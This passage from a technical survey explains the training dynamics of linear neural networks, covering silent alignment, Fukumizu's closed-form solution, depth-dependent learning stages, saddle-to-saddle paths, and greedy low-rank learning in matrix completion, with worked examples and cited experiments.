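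With several outputs, Atanasov and colleagues require the slowest alignment to finish before the fastest learning begins. For the four items, the slowest alignment time τ/s is 1. The strongest mode's half-time is only 1.49 for a₀ = 0.001 and rises to 5.41 for a₀ = 10⁻¹², so alignment is silent only when a₀ is very small. The condition also concerns how long the modes take to stand out from directions the data don't use. Two modes of similar strength take longer to separate, because their ratio changes at a rate set by the difference between their strengths.

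Correlated inputs interfere with silent alignment because the map then has to turn again, away from Σʸˣ, while the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues measured this interference by training a nonlinear network, whose hidden units set negative values to zero, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs whitened to different degrees. When the inputs were less white, the kernel kept changing direction as the loss fell, and regression with the final kernel matched the network less well, though still better than regression with the initial kernel.

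The effect was clear even in a nonlinear network when the inputs were fully whitened. On 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, the kernel had settled into its final direction by about time 50, while its size and the loss began to change only around time 300. In deeper linear networks, the alignment time grows as fast as the learning time when the starting weights shrink, so the argument that relies on separate timescales fails, although alignment still came first in simulations.

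### An exact solution for unaligned weights

The linear equations cover the early phase, and the sigmoid covers a mode that is already aligned. A solution that Kenji Fukumizu published in 1998 covers both. Put the two layers into one matrix Q, with W₁ᵀ on top and W₂ below it, so that each column contains one hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Let F be the symmetric matrix with Σʸˣ in its lower left block, the transpose of Σʸˣ in its upper right block and zeros elsewhere. If the inputs are white and the layers are exactly balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, the two training equations combine into

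τ dQ/dt = FQ − ½QQᵀQ.

The first term gives the linear growth near the origin, and the second contains everything that the linear equations leave out. With τ = 1 the solution is

QQᵀ = exp(Ft) Q₀ [I + Q₀ᵀM(t)Q₀]⁻¹ Q₀ᵀ exp(Ft), where M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(2Fr) dr.

The lower left block of QQᵀ is the network's map, W₂W₁. The factor exp(Ft)Q₀ solves the linear equations. While the weights are small, the matrix in square brackets is close to the identity, so the linear solution is accurate. As the weights grow, the inverse of this matrix becomes small in the directions that have grown most, which stops each mode at its full strength. For a single aligned mode, the expression reduces to the sigmoid.

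The starting weights Q₀ can point in any direction, so the formula includes how the map turns and how the modes compete. Exact balance is the more restrictive assumption, because independent random weights are only approximately balanced. Dominé, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, extended the solution to a broad class of starting weights, following a 2022 paper of the same title by Lukas Braun and colleagues. They also derived formulas for the tangent kernel and for the similarity of hidden activities across inputs.

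*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) relaxes the balance condition. The difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ no longer has to be zero but may be any multiple λ of the identity matrix. Gradient flow conserves this difference, so the condition needs to hold only at the start. Whitened inputs remain necessary, along with a condition on the layer sizes. The paper describes these assumptions as strictly weaker than those of Fukumizu and of Braun and colleagues. (Large values of λ lead towards the lazy regime, a matter for the later discussion of starting weights.)

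### Alignment and learning on two timescales

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) used this kind of solution in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* to follow a network from unaligned weights to the end of training. Their inputs are white. The second layer starts at zero, and the first layer starts as √(2ρ) times a random matrix with orthonormal rows, so ρ has the scale of a squared weight, like a₀. The imbalance between the layers is 2ρ times the identity, so the closed form still applies with small changes to F.

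Aditya Varre and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a network has at least as many hidden units as inputs, this kind of initialization gives the map the singular directions of Σʸˣ from the start of training. The network here has fewer hidden units than inputs, so its first layer initially responds to only a random subspace of the inputs, and the map's singular directions have to rotate into line with those of Σʸˣ during training.

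At a fixed time t, the map divided by ρ approaches a fixed nonzero matrix as ρ goes to zero. The map itself shrinks to zero, but in this limit its singular directions don't depend on ρ. Martin and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the space spanned by the map's k leading directions and the space spanned by the data's k strongest modes shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2(s_k − s_{k+1})t), where τ = 1 here and below. For the strongest of the four modes, this bound falls by a factor of ten every 1.26 units of time. Alignment therefore takes a time of order one, however small the starting weights are, and the loss stays at its initial value during that time.

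Learning takes a time of order ln(1/ρ). Write the time as a multiple m of this logarithm,

t = m ln(1/ρ).

A mode's learned strength starts at order ρ and initially grows as exp(2st), so the linear equations give

ρ · exp(2sm ln(1/ρ)) = ρ^(1 − 2sm).

As ρ goes to zero, this vanishes if s is below 1/(2m) and grows without limit in the linear equations if s is above 1/(2m). In the full equations, a mode with s above 1/(2m) reaches its full strength. At time m ln(1/ρ), a network with enough hidden units has therefore completely learned every mode stronger than 1/(2m) and none of the weaker ones.

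For the four items, the limit already gives good estimates of the half-times of aligned modes:

| Mode | m = 1/(2s) | Time for ρ = 0.000001 | Half-time for a₀ = 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All living things | 0.189 | 2.61 | 2.79 |
| Animals against plants | 0.289 | 3.99 | 4.15 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.500 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Oak against rose | 0.500 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Gidel and colleagues obtained the same steps in their limit for whitened inputs, and Martin and colleagues present this part of their result as already known. Between two steps, the map contains exactly the modes above the threshold, so the network is at a saddle.

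### From separate steps to a continuous sweep

The new part of the work concerns large networks, where Martin and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion. The number of modes grows with them, so the strengths fill an interval more and more densely. For a fixed ρ, the gaps between neighbouring strengths eventually become too small to give separate steps.

In this limit the threshold 1/(2m) falls continuously through the strengths. Each mode still goes from unlearned to learned almost at once on the logarithmic timescale, but so many modes do this at slightly different times that the loss falls smoothly. The remaining loss comes entirely from the modes below the threshold, not from misaligned directions. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even when the network learns one mode after another. The order of the limits matters, because in a network of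 fixed size with distinct strengths, a small enough ρ makes the loss fall in steps again.

The speed of alignment also depends on the number of hidden units. If there are more hidden units than modes, the distance between the input directions that the map uses and those of the data still shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the weakest mode. If there are fewer, the squared distance shrinks only as 1/t, because the strongest modes have to outgrow the rest and those just above the cutoff grow hardly faster than those just below it. The alignment time doesn't depend on ρ in either case.

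Martin and colleagues tested the theory by running gradient descent on networks with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, using a learning rate of 0.001 and averaging over ten runs. One set of runs had 375 hidden units and 275 modes. When they plotted the alignment error against ordinary time, the curves for different values of ρ fell onto the predicted curve. The loss curves did not, because a smaller ρ kept the loss flat for longer. When they plotted the loss against t/ln(1/ρ) instead, the curves approached a common limit as ρ decreased.

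In smaller networks, the loss fell in separate steps, and its curve came closer to a staircase as ρ shrank. This happened both with 24 inputs, 13 hidden units and 21 modes, and with 96 inputs, 52 hidden units and 86 modes. These runs used a learning rate of 0.002, and halving it moved the steps by less than 0.1 percent.

Further runs to show the sweep again used 500 inputs and outputs, but with 275 hidden units, 450 modes and ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰. The singular values of the map rose from zero in order, from largest to smallest, until no hidden units were left. The starting weights were far smaller than any that practitioners use, but the formulas for finite ρ don't need such extreme values. At ρ = 0.1, the spectra and alignment distances of a network with 800 inputs differed from the theory by at most about 0.001.

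The closed form depends on whitened inputs, but the early alignment probably doesn't, since the input correlation matrix doesn't appear in the linear equations. For correlated inputs, Martin and colleagues expect that the later order of learning may depend on the training path as well as on strengths fixed in advance by the data. They also warn that a learning-rate schedule based only on the loss could disturb the alignment phase, because the loss hardly changes while the directions turn.

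## How depth sharpens the stages

In a two-layer network, the gaps between the half-times grow only with the logarithm of 1/a₀. With three or more weight matrices, they grow as a power of 1/a₀, so separate stages appear even when the starting weights are only moderately small.

### The equation for N layers

Saxe and colleagues extended their decoupled starting weights to any depth. The output directions of each layer must match the input directions of the next, so that a mode passes through the network without mixing with the others. Each layer then multiplies the mode by a single number, and the learned strength is the product of these numbers, a = p₁p₂ ⋯ p_N. For whitened inputs, each number changes in proportion to the error times the product of all the other numbers:

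τ dpₗ/dt = (s − a) · a/pₗ.

As with two layers, the differences pᵢ² − pⱼ² never change. If the layers are balanced, each of them carries p = a^(1/N). The product rule then adds up N equal contributions:

τ da/dt = N a^(2 − 2/N) (s − a).

With N = 1 this is the equation of the single-layer network, and with N = 2 it is the logistic equation. With N = 3 the right-hand side is 3a^(4/3)(s − a).

Balance is a natural assumption for small starting weights at any depth. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) notes that a path leaving the origin must be balanced, because the conserved differences are zero there. If the weights start at size ε instead, the differences stay at about ε², which is negligible once the weights have grown.

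Published versions of this equation look different. Saxe and colleagues count layers of units, so their formula has N − 1 where this one has N. Gissin and colleagues count weight matrices, but divide the loss by a factor that depends on depth, which removes the N in front. This makes their learning times N times longer but doesn't change the overlap between stages.

### A wait that grows as a power

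While a is far below s, its relative growth rate, (da/dt)/a, is

(Ns/τ) a^(1 − 2/N).

For N = 2 this is the constant 2s/τ, which gives exponential growth. For N of 3 or more, the rate itself shrinks towards zero with a, so a tiny mode is almost frozen and then speeds up as it grows. (The origin of such a network is a non-strict saddle, with no downward curvature to drive exponential growth.)

Integrating the early equation for N of 3 or more gives

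a^(−(1 − 2/N)) = a₀^(−(1 − 2/N)) − (N − 2)st/τ.

The right-hand side reaches zero at

T = τ / [(N − 2) s a₀^(1 − 2/N)].

In this approximation a would become infinite at T. In the full equation it levels off at s instead, at a time close to T if a₀ is small. For N = 3, the half-learning time is approximately

t½ = τ/(s a₀^(1/3)) − 0.85 τ/s^(4/3),

and the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 2.0 τ/s^(4/3), whatever the value of a₀. A start a thousand times smaller makes T ten times longer but leaves the rise as short as before. In a two-layer network it would only add 3.45 τ/s to the wait.

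The difference is already large for the four items at a₀ = 0.001, with τ = 1:

| Mode | N = 2, 10% to 90% | N = 3, 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All living things (√7) | 1.07 to 1.90 | 3.22 to 3.77 |
| Animals against plants (√3) | 1.52 to 2.79 | 4.79 to 5.76 |
| Each narrow contrast (1) | 2.35 to 4.55 | 7.95 to 9.96 |

The stages overlap in the two-layer network but not in the three-layer one, even though each layer of the three-layer network starts with more of the mode, 0.1 instead of 0.032. At time 4.3, between the first two rises, the three-layer network has a loss of 2.39, which is closer to the saddle's loss of 2.5 than the two-layer network came with a₀ = 0.000001. If the three-layer network also starts from a₀ = 0.000001, its half-times are 37.6, 57.3 and 99.2.

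The power law also makes the timing more sensitive to chance differences in starting strength. If s/a₀ is a million, a tenfold difference in a₀ changes the half-time of a three-layer network by a factor of about 2.15, compared with 17 percent for a two-layer network. Unequal starts can even reverse the order of learning. In a three-layer network with decoupled modes, the distinction between animals and plants is learned before the mode for all living things if it starts more than about 3.6 times as strong. Shrinking both starting strengths by the same factor would restore the order with two layers, but not with three.

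### How small the start must be

Gissin and colleagues remove this complication by giving every mode the same a₀. In their basic model, each feature weight is non-negative, is the Nth power of a trainable number, and obeys the same equation as the modes. Their definition of incremental learning requires the stronger value to reach the high fraction, which can be anything between ¾ and 1, before the weaker value reaches the low fraction, which can be anything below ¼.

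Their main theorem bounds a*, the largest starting strength that gives incremental learning. Let r be the ratio of the two mode strengths, with the weaker equal to 1, and take 90 and 10 percent as the fractions. For N = 2 the theorem gives

0.1 · (1/(9r))^(10/(r − 1)) ≤ a* ≤ 0.1 · (1/(9r))^(0.9/(r − 1)),

and for N of 3 or more

0.1 · ((r − 1)/(r + 9))^(N/(N − 2)) ≤ a* ≤ 0.1 · ((r − 1)/(r − 0.1))^(N/(N − 2)).

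As r approaches 1, the bounds on a₀ shrink exponentially in 1/(r − 1) for two-layer networks, but only as a power of r − 1 for deeper ones. Gissin and colleagues call this a dynamical depth separation. It arises because the weaker mode's waiting time must exceed the stronger mode's by at least the length of a rise. For N = 3 the difference is roughly (r − 1)/a₀^(1/3), so a₀ only has to shrink as the cube of r − 1.

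Solving the learning equation exactly shows how tight the bounds are:

| N | Ratio r | Lower bound | Exact a* | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00069 | 0.0074 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000022 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.000075 | 0.0145 | 0.0146 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.00000075 | 0.00056 | 0.00060 |

For a ratio of 1.2, each layer of a two-layer network has to start at about 0.0000036, while each layer of a three-layer network can start at 0.083. Layers beyond the third help less. In the limit of infinite depth, a* for this ratio is about 0.014.

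The lower bounds are very loose. To account for the stronger mode's slowdown near its final value, the proof assumes the slowest speed, a tenth of the unhindered speed, over most of the rise. For N = 2, that factor of ten appears in the exponent. The two-layer upper bound errs in the opposite direction because it almost ignores the slowdown.

The upper bound for N of 3 or more looks tight partly because of a mistake in the last step of its proof. That step drops a term, which makes the condition stricter, but steps in deriving an upper bound can only relax the condition. With the term restored, the bounds for N = 3 are 0.027 and 0.0024. The printed bounds still hold at these two ratios, but the printed bound fails at a ratio of 10, where it is 0.0751 and the exact threshold is 0.0753. The contrast between exponential and power-law dependence doesn't depend on this step. For deeper models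 with finite learning rates, Gissin and colleagues give only an informal argument.

### Matrices, quadratic units and single features

Gissin and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in larger models. In matrix sensing, the task is to recover an unknown matrix from measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. If the model is a product of N matrices that all start as the same small multiple of the identity, the target is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the loss compares the product with the target entry by entry, then the product's singular values follow the N-layer equation exactly.

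The experiments started from random weights with singular values of about 0.0001, and the target was a 50 × 50 matrix with four nonzero singular values. There were fewer measurements than parameters, so many matrices fitted the data. A model with a single weight matrix failed to recover the target, and its five largest singular values all became nonzero. Deeper models learned the singular values one after another, which favours low-rank solutions. With very few measurements, the singular values already learned shifted each time a new one appeared. In that case, the stages have to be far enough apart for the model to settle between them.

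Quadratic networks are nonlinear because their hidden units square their inputs. The output is the sum of the squares, xᵀWᵀWx. In simulations with the squared loss, the network learned the singular values of WᵀW together and overshot their final values. They therefore didn't behave like modes with N = 2, even though W appears twice in the output. For Gaussian inputs, the average output is the sum of these singular values, so when the average is too low, the error pushes all of them up at once.

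Removing the average error from the loss recovers the logistic equation. Gissin and colleagues also kept the squared loss and added a trainable constant to the output, which can correct the average much faster than the tiny singular values grow. When this constant started at its best initial value, the stages reappeared, and on a small data set the network found the low-rank solution. Multiplying weights together is therefore not enough to produce staged learning if the loss strongly couples the modes.

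They tested diagonal networks, in which each input feature has its own chain of N weights, on classification. They drew 200 random examples with 100 features and assigned the labels using only four of the features. Over 100 runs, models with N = 1 came close to the max-margin solution, which uses many features. This solution is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Deeper models learned features one by one and ended much closer to the four-feature rule, especially when their starting weights were small. Convolutional linear networks showed the same pattern in the frequencies of their weights, even when the weights started at random values and were not shared.

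A separate test compared a depth-5 model with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit and then refits all the chosen features. The task was to build a signal of 80 numbers from a dictionary of 1,000 features. The two methods picked very similar features when the signal contained few features, but agreed less as that number grew. Gissin and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite starting weights and learning rate.

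### Very deep networks

As N grows with a₀ fixed, the learning equation approaches

τ da/dt = N a²(s − a),

with the solution

t = (τ/N) [ (1/s²) ln R + 1/(sa₀) − 1/(sa) ], where R = a(s − a₀)/(a₀(s − a)).

The factor 1/N suggests that an infinitely deep network learns instantly. Saxe and colleagues point out that this holds only in continuous time. The curvature of the loss at the minimum is proportional to N s^(2 − 2/N), so the learning rate has to fall roughly as 1/N to keep the steps stable. With this correction, the number of steps is proportional to ln R for two weight matrices and to

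ln R + s/a₀ − s/a

in the limit of infinite depth. The delay caused by depth is finite, but it is about s/a₀ when a₀ is small. The number of steps to reach 99 percent of s, up to the same constant factor, shows how much the start matters:

| Starting strength | N = 2 | Infinite depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 s | 11.5 | 1,010 |
| 0.5 s | 4.6 | 5.6 |

To test the prediction, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks to classify the MNIST digits. The networks had 3 to 100 layers of units, or 2 to 99 weight matrices, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. They started from decoupled weights with a₀ = 0.001 and trained on all 50,000 images at every step. For each of fifteen depths, the researchers tried twenty learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the one that reached a fixed training error soonest. The learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell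 roughly as 1/N.

This result is measured in training steps, and each step takes more computation in a deeper network. It also depends on the decoupled start, which requires knowing the modes of the data in advance. The weights of the deepest networks were also not small. With 99 matrices, a mode strength of 0.001 means that each layer multiplies the mode by 0.93, compared with 0.032 in a network with two matrices.

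If each layer's starting strength stays fixed instead, a₀ shrinks exponentially with depth. With 99 layers that each start at 0.5, a₀ is about 10⁻³⁰ and the wait T is about 10²⁷ τ/s. Depth therefore makes learning impractically slow if each layer's starting strength stays fixed, but not if the whole product's does.

Saxe and colleagues also started networks from random weights scaled so that each layer preserves the length of a typical vector on average, but learning time still grew with depth. A product of many such matrices strongly amplifies a few directions and shrinks almost all the others, which leaves most modes with a tiny a₀. Random orthogonal matrices preserve every length exactly, so their product does too. Learning time didn't depend on depth in networks that started from orthogonal matrices, or in networks whose layers had first been trained to reproduce their own inputs. Saxe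 and colleagues describe the advantage over scaled random weights as modest at around six layers and much larger in very deep networks.

A deep network may also have only a few layers that start with small weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider a chain in which the first r layers start at ε and the others at order one. Only the small layers need to grow, so the wait is of order ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and ε^(−(r − 2)) for r of 3 or more, whatever the total depth. For example, a hundred-layer network with two small layers has the same logarithmic delay as a two-layer network that starts small. With one small layer, the wait doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

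After the wait, depth can speed learning up. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks with one output and uncorrelated inputs whose variances fall off as a power law. From small random weights, they find the same escape times as the balanced equation, logarithmic for N = 2 and a power law beyond. On tasks where many low-variance directions matter, the weights keep growing long after the escape, and in a deeper network this growth speeds up the remaining directions more. The loss then falls as a power of the time since the escape, with exponent

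pN/(1 + p(N − 1)),

where p, between 0 and 1 for such tasks, measures how easy the task is. For p = 0.4 the exponent rises from 0.40 with one matrix to 0.57 with two and 0.67 with three. On easier tasks, with p above 1, the exponent is p at every depth.

For the difficult tasks, Watanabe and colleagues prove that the same exponents hold when the weights start at ordinary size, with no long wait. Deeper linear networks also improved faster from these starting weights on a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images. The theoretical exponents were harder to see at greater depth, because the weights grow far beyond their starting size only when the input has a very large number of dimensions.

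## From saddle to saddle in matrix networks

A network that starts with very small weights repeats the same cycle several times. It leaves a saddle along the strongest mode it has not yet learned, the loss drops, and the network approaches another saddle. It stays near that saddle while the next mode grows from a tiny size.

### The cycle in the four-item example

For the two-layer network with τ = 1, aligned and balanced weights, and a₀ = 10⁻¹², the loss is ½ ∑ᵢ (sᵢ − aᵢ)², where sᵢ is the strength of mode i and aᵢ is the strength the network has learned for it.

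| Period | Modes in the map | Loss midway through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4.99 | None | 6.00 |
| 5.82 to 7.50 | All living things | 2.48 |
| 8.77 to 12.72 | The above, and animals against plants | 1.00 |
| From 14.91 | All four | Below 0.01, falling to 0 |

Between these periods, a mode rises from 10 to 90 percent of its strength. In the first drop, the loss falls from 5.3 to 2.5 in 0.83 units of time, after a wait six times as long.

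The network comes so close to a saddle because a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all exactly zero also has zero gradients, so it stays inactive. A wide network with only one active unit therefore trains exactly like a network with one hidden unit, for which the map with loss 2.5 is the best possible. In the real run, the other units' weights are tiny but not zero. Training first brings the network close to the one-unit solution, and then these small weights grow until the network moves away from it. Zhang and colleagues describe the whole cycle as movement between invariant manifolds (sets that gradient flow never leaves if it starts exactly inside one). The weights evolve near one manifold, approach a saddle on it, and switch to another.

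The second wait is shorter than the first because the next mode, animals against plants, has been growing since the beginning. It grows as exp(2√3 t) whether or not the network has learned the stronger mode, and by time 5.82 it has already gone from 10⁻¹² to about 0.0006. The two narrow contrasts grow more slowly and reach only 0.00004 by time 8.77, so the wait for them is longer.

These two contrasts then rise together because their strengths are equal. There is a saddle with loss 0.5 whose map lacks just one of them, but training doesn't pause there. For one contrast to reach 90 percent before the other reached 10 percent, it would have to start about 81 times as large, and random weights spread over many hidden units don't produce such a large difference between the two. The number of learned modes therefore goes straight from two to four.

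Wendin and Altafini saw the same cycle in a network of five weight matrices that started from small weights. The network had 11 inputs, four hidden layers of six units each and four outputs. Once it had learned a singular value, that value and its directions stopped changing.

### What is proved about the path

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) asked how much of this holds without aligned starting weights. They allow any number of weight matrices and any smooth convex loss on the linear map the network computes, as long as the zero map isn't optimal. They draw the starting weights independently from a Gaussian, multiply them by a factor α, and study the limit as α goes to zero.

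At any fixed time the weights also go to zero in this limit, so time has to be measured from a later moment. Jacot and colleagues use the escape time, when the weights first reach some small fixed size. They prove that the path after this time converges to the path of a network with a single unit in each hidden layer, leaving the origin along the strongest mode. The limiting path is unique up to a rotation of the hidden units, which doesn't affect the map. The strongest mode is the leading singular direction of the cost's gradient at the zero map. For the squared loss this gradient is proportional to Σʸˣ, and the theorem requires its largest singular value to be unique.

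The proof compares the loss near the origin with its leading Taylor term, which is of order N because all lower derivatives vanish. The fastest escape paths of this approximation can be calculated exactly. Along them, every layer has rank one, all layers grow equally, and they line up with the strongest mode. Jacot and colleagues then prove that the sufficiently fast escape paths of the true loss correspond one to one with those of the approximation and stay close to them. The classical result of this type, the Hartman–Grobman theorem, matches paths to those of the linearized equations. It doesn't preserve their speed in general, and it can't be used at the origin when N is 3 or more, because the linear part is zero there.

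For two or three weight matrices, the theorem holds with probability 1. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues prove only that the probability is at least ½, because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. Flipping every sign in one layer flips the sign of the map, so half of the random starts have a loss slightly below that of the zero map. Gradient flow can't increase the loss, so it can't get stuck there from those starts. They expect the true probability to be 1.

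The rest of the path is conjectured to pass through a sequence of saddles until the network reaches a global minimum or diverges. The k-th saddle is a local minimum of a network with only k units per hidden layer. The paper gives two reasons why the proof for the first step can't just be repeated at later saddles. First, a run could arrive at the next saddle from a bad direction, for instance with no component along the mode that should grow next. Gaussian starting weights exclude this at the origin, but at later saddles the direction of arrival depends on the training path. Adding a little noise near each saddle would remove the problem, but it would also change the algorithm being studied. Second, in networks with three or more matrices, the later saddles have a different shape from the origin. The surface curves upwards along the weights already in use and is flat to high order along the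 others, which complicates the analysis.

With two layers and whitened inputs, the closed-form solution avoids both problems because it follows the tiny modes from the start. The threshold result of Martin and colleagues therefore covers the entire sequence for their partly random starting weights, and they also prove that the intermediate maps are strict saddles. They credit Gidel and colleagues, Varre and colleagues (2023), and a 2026 blog post by Francis Bach, *Closed-form dynamics beyond quadratics*, with describing these steps. The full path is also known for diagonal networks, which a later section covers. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) computes each saddle and jump time for them.

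*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists diagonal networks and some two-layer networks, under assumptions on the data, as the rigorously established cases, and calls the wider claim a conjecture. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) studies how gradient flow escapes later saddles in homogeneous networks, whose output scales as a power of the overall weight size. It starts the flow near a saddle where one group of weights is zero, so it does not show how training reaches that saddle.

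### Width and the size of the starting weights

In the theorem on the first path, the width is fixed while the weights shrink. Jacot and colleagues also study where random weights lie on the loss surface as the width w of the hidden layers grows. They give each weight a variance of w^(−γ), with γ at least 1 − 1/N so that the starting map doesn't diverge, and compare the distances from these weights to the nearest global minimum and the nearest saddle.

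| Exponent γ | Distance to nearest minimum | Distance to nearest saddle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | Shrinks as w^(−(1 − γ)(N − 1)/2) | Grows as w^((1 − γ)/2) |
| 1 | Stays of order one | Stays of order one |
| Above 1 | Stays of order one | Shrinks as w^(−(γ − 1)/2) |

With three or more matrices, setting only the first and last to zero gives a saddle that can be nearer than the origin. The number of weights in these two matrices is proportional to w, and each weight has size about w^(−γ/2), which explains the last entry in the table.

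In simulations with four weight matrices, widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, and ten random starts each, the plateaus changed with width as these distances suggest. As the width grew, they disappeared for γ below 1 and became longer for γ above 1. At γ = 1, they were about equally long for widths of 100 and 1,000. The claim that every γ above 1 leads to the same saddle-to-saddle behaviour as the limit of vanishing weights is again a conjecture.

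### Data that many maps fit

When the data determine the final map, as in the four-item example, the saddles affect only the path training takes to reach it. In matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the blank cells of a matrix from the known ones, the saddles may also affect which map training reaches. A linear network can do this task if we treat its map as the matrix and compute the loss only on the known cells. With enough hidden units, the network can represent any choice of values for the blank cells, so the values it ends up with depend only on training.

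The saddle-to-saddle picture suggests that training searches for a rank-1 matrix that fits the known cells, then a rank-2 matrix, and so on, stopping at the first rank that works. This would be useful when the true matrix has low rank, because the network would recover it without anyone specifying the rank.

Jacot and colleagues tested the idea on a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, using four weight matrices, 100 hidden units per layer and γ = 2. The loss plateaued three times, at the origin and at saddles of rank 1 and 2. They also trained networks on a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 with 20 percent of its entries known. In the lazy regime (γ below 1), the final maps had almost full rank and predicted the unknown entries no better than filling in zeros. With γ above 1, the error on the unknown entries approached zero.

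An older proposal explains such results through a norm instead of the rank. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, and minimizing it is a standard way to find low-rank fillings. In 2017 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from very small weights converges to the filling with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for a special case in which the measurements commute. (As in matrix sensing, each measurement has its own matrix of weights. The measurements commute if the order in which these matrices multiply makes no difference.)

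Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended this proof from two weight matrices to any number. Their experiments showed that depth affects the outcome, although the extended proof, taken at face value, implies that it does not. They completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 using two, three or four weight matrices. Each hidden layer had 100 units, and the learning rate and the standard deviation of the starting weights were both 0.001.

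With many known entries, all the networks recovered the matrix, and so did nuclear-norm minimization. With few known entries, the networks with three and four matrices were much more accurate than the one with two. All of them ended with a larger nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution but a smaller effective rank, a smooth measure of how many singular values matter. Dividing the starting weights by 2 or 4 brought the network with two matrices closer to low rank and made no visible difference to the deeper ones, as we would expect from the thresholds for staged learning.

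### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, turned "rank 1, then rank 2" into an explicit algorithm. They work with symmetric maps W = UUᵀ, which have no negative eigenvalues, and show that the general two-layer problem reduces to this one. Let E be the negative gradient of the cost with respect to W. In matrix completion, E contains the remaining error in each known cell and zero in each blank one. Greedy low-rank learning starts from W = 0 and repeats four steps:

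1. Find the eigenvector of E with the largest eigenvalue.
2. Add a hidden unit with tiny weights along this direction.
3. Train all the units together until they stop changing.
4. Stop if E has no positive eigenvalue left. Otherwise return to step 1.

The stopping rule works because the cost is convex in W, so at a stationary point where E has no positive eigenvalue, no other allowed map fits better.

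Unlike older greedy algorithms such as rank-1 matrix pursuit, the method trains all units in step 3. Rank-1 matrix pursuit fixes each direction when it is added and afterwards adjusts only the coefficients. In matrix completion the directions need to change, because the missing entries usually make the first direction found somewhat wrong. Li and colleagues compared the methods on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with about a quarter of the entries known. Greedy low-rank learning recovered the matrix completely, while rank-1 matrix pursuit and nuclear-norm minimization did not. Gradient descent from small weights did better than those two.

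Their theorems connect the algorithm to gradient flow. If the largest eigenvalue of E at the origin is unique, the flow follows the algorithm's first phase ever more closely as the starting weights are made smaller. They prove the same for later phases, provided that the flow approaches each saddle with a definite component along the next direction. They expect this condition to hold generically but leave its proof to future work. Jacot and colleagues found the same gap.

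As in the theorem on early growth, how small the initial weights must be depends on the ratio of the two largest growth rates, here the eigenvalues μ₁ and μ₂ of E at the origin. In a two-layer network, a starting map of size α leaves an unwanted remainder of order at least α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁). Hiding entries of the matrix brings the two eigenvalues closer together. In the main experiment, the true matrix had leading eigenvalues of 17.41 and 8.85, but with 30 percent of its entries known, E had leading eigenvalues of 6.23 and 5.41. To make the remainder ten times smaller, α would have to shrink by a factor of about 110 if every entry were known, and by about 40 million if 30 percent were.

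Li and colleagues accordingly varied the size of the starting map from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁹⁶, with 20 random starts at each size. The path of gradient descent converged to that of the greedy algorithm, but starting maps this small are of no practical interest. Networks with three or four weight matrices followed the greedy path much more closely at sizes between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. In these deeper networks, the remainder at the end of a successful rank-1 phase is of order α itself, whatever the eigenvalues are. Li and colleagues prove this for starting weights proportional to the identity, under some regularity conditions, and suspect that something similar holds in later phases.

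### Cases against the nuclear norm

To refute the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, Li and colleagues constructed a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with three known values and their mirror images. The cell in row 1, column 3 is 1, and the cells in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are both R, a number above 1. Two fillings stand out:

| Filling | Rank | Nuclear norm | For R = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
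| Smallest nuclear norm | 2 | 4R | 400 |
| The product zzᵀ with z = (1, R, 1, R) | 1 | 2R² + 2 | 20,002 |

Gradient flow from vanishing weights ends at the rank-1 filling. In its first phase the map has the form zzᵀ with z = (x, y, x, y), so only two numbers change, and they follow the gradient of

½(x² − 1)² + (xy − R)².

This function has three stationary points, (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). The flow can't return to the origin because the loss is already below its value there, so it ends at one of the other two points. Both give the rank-1 filling, which fits every known cell, so there is no second phase.

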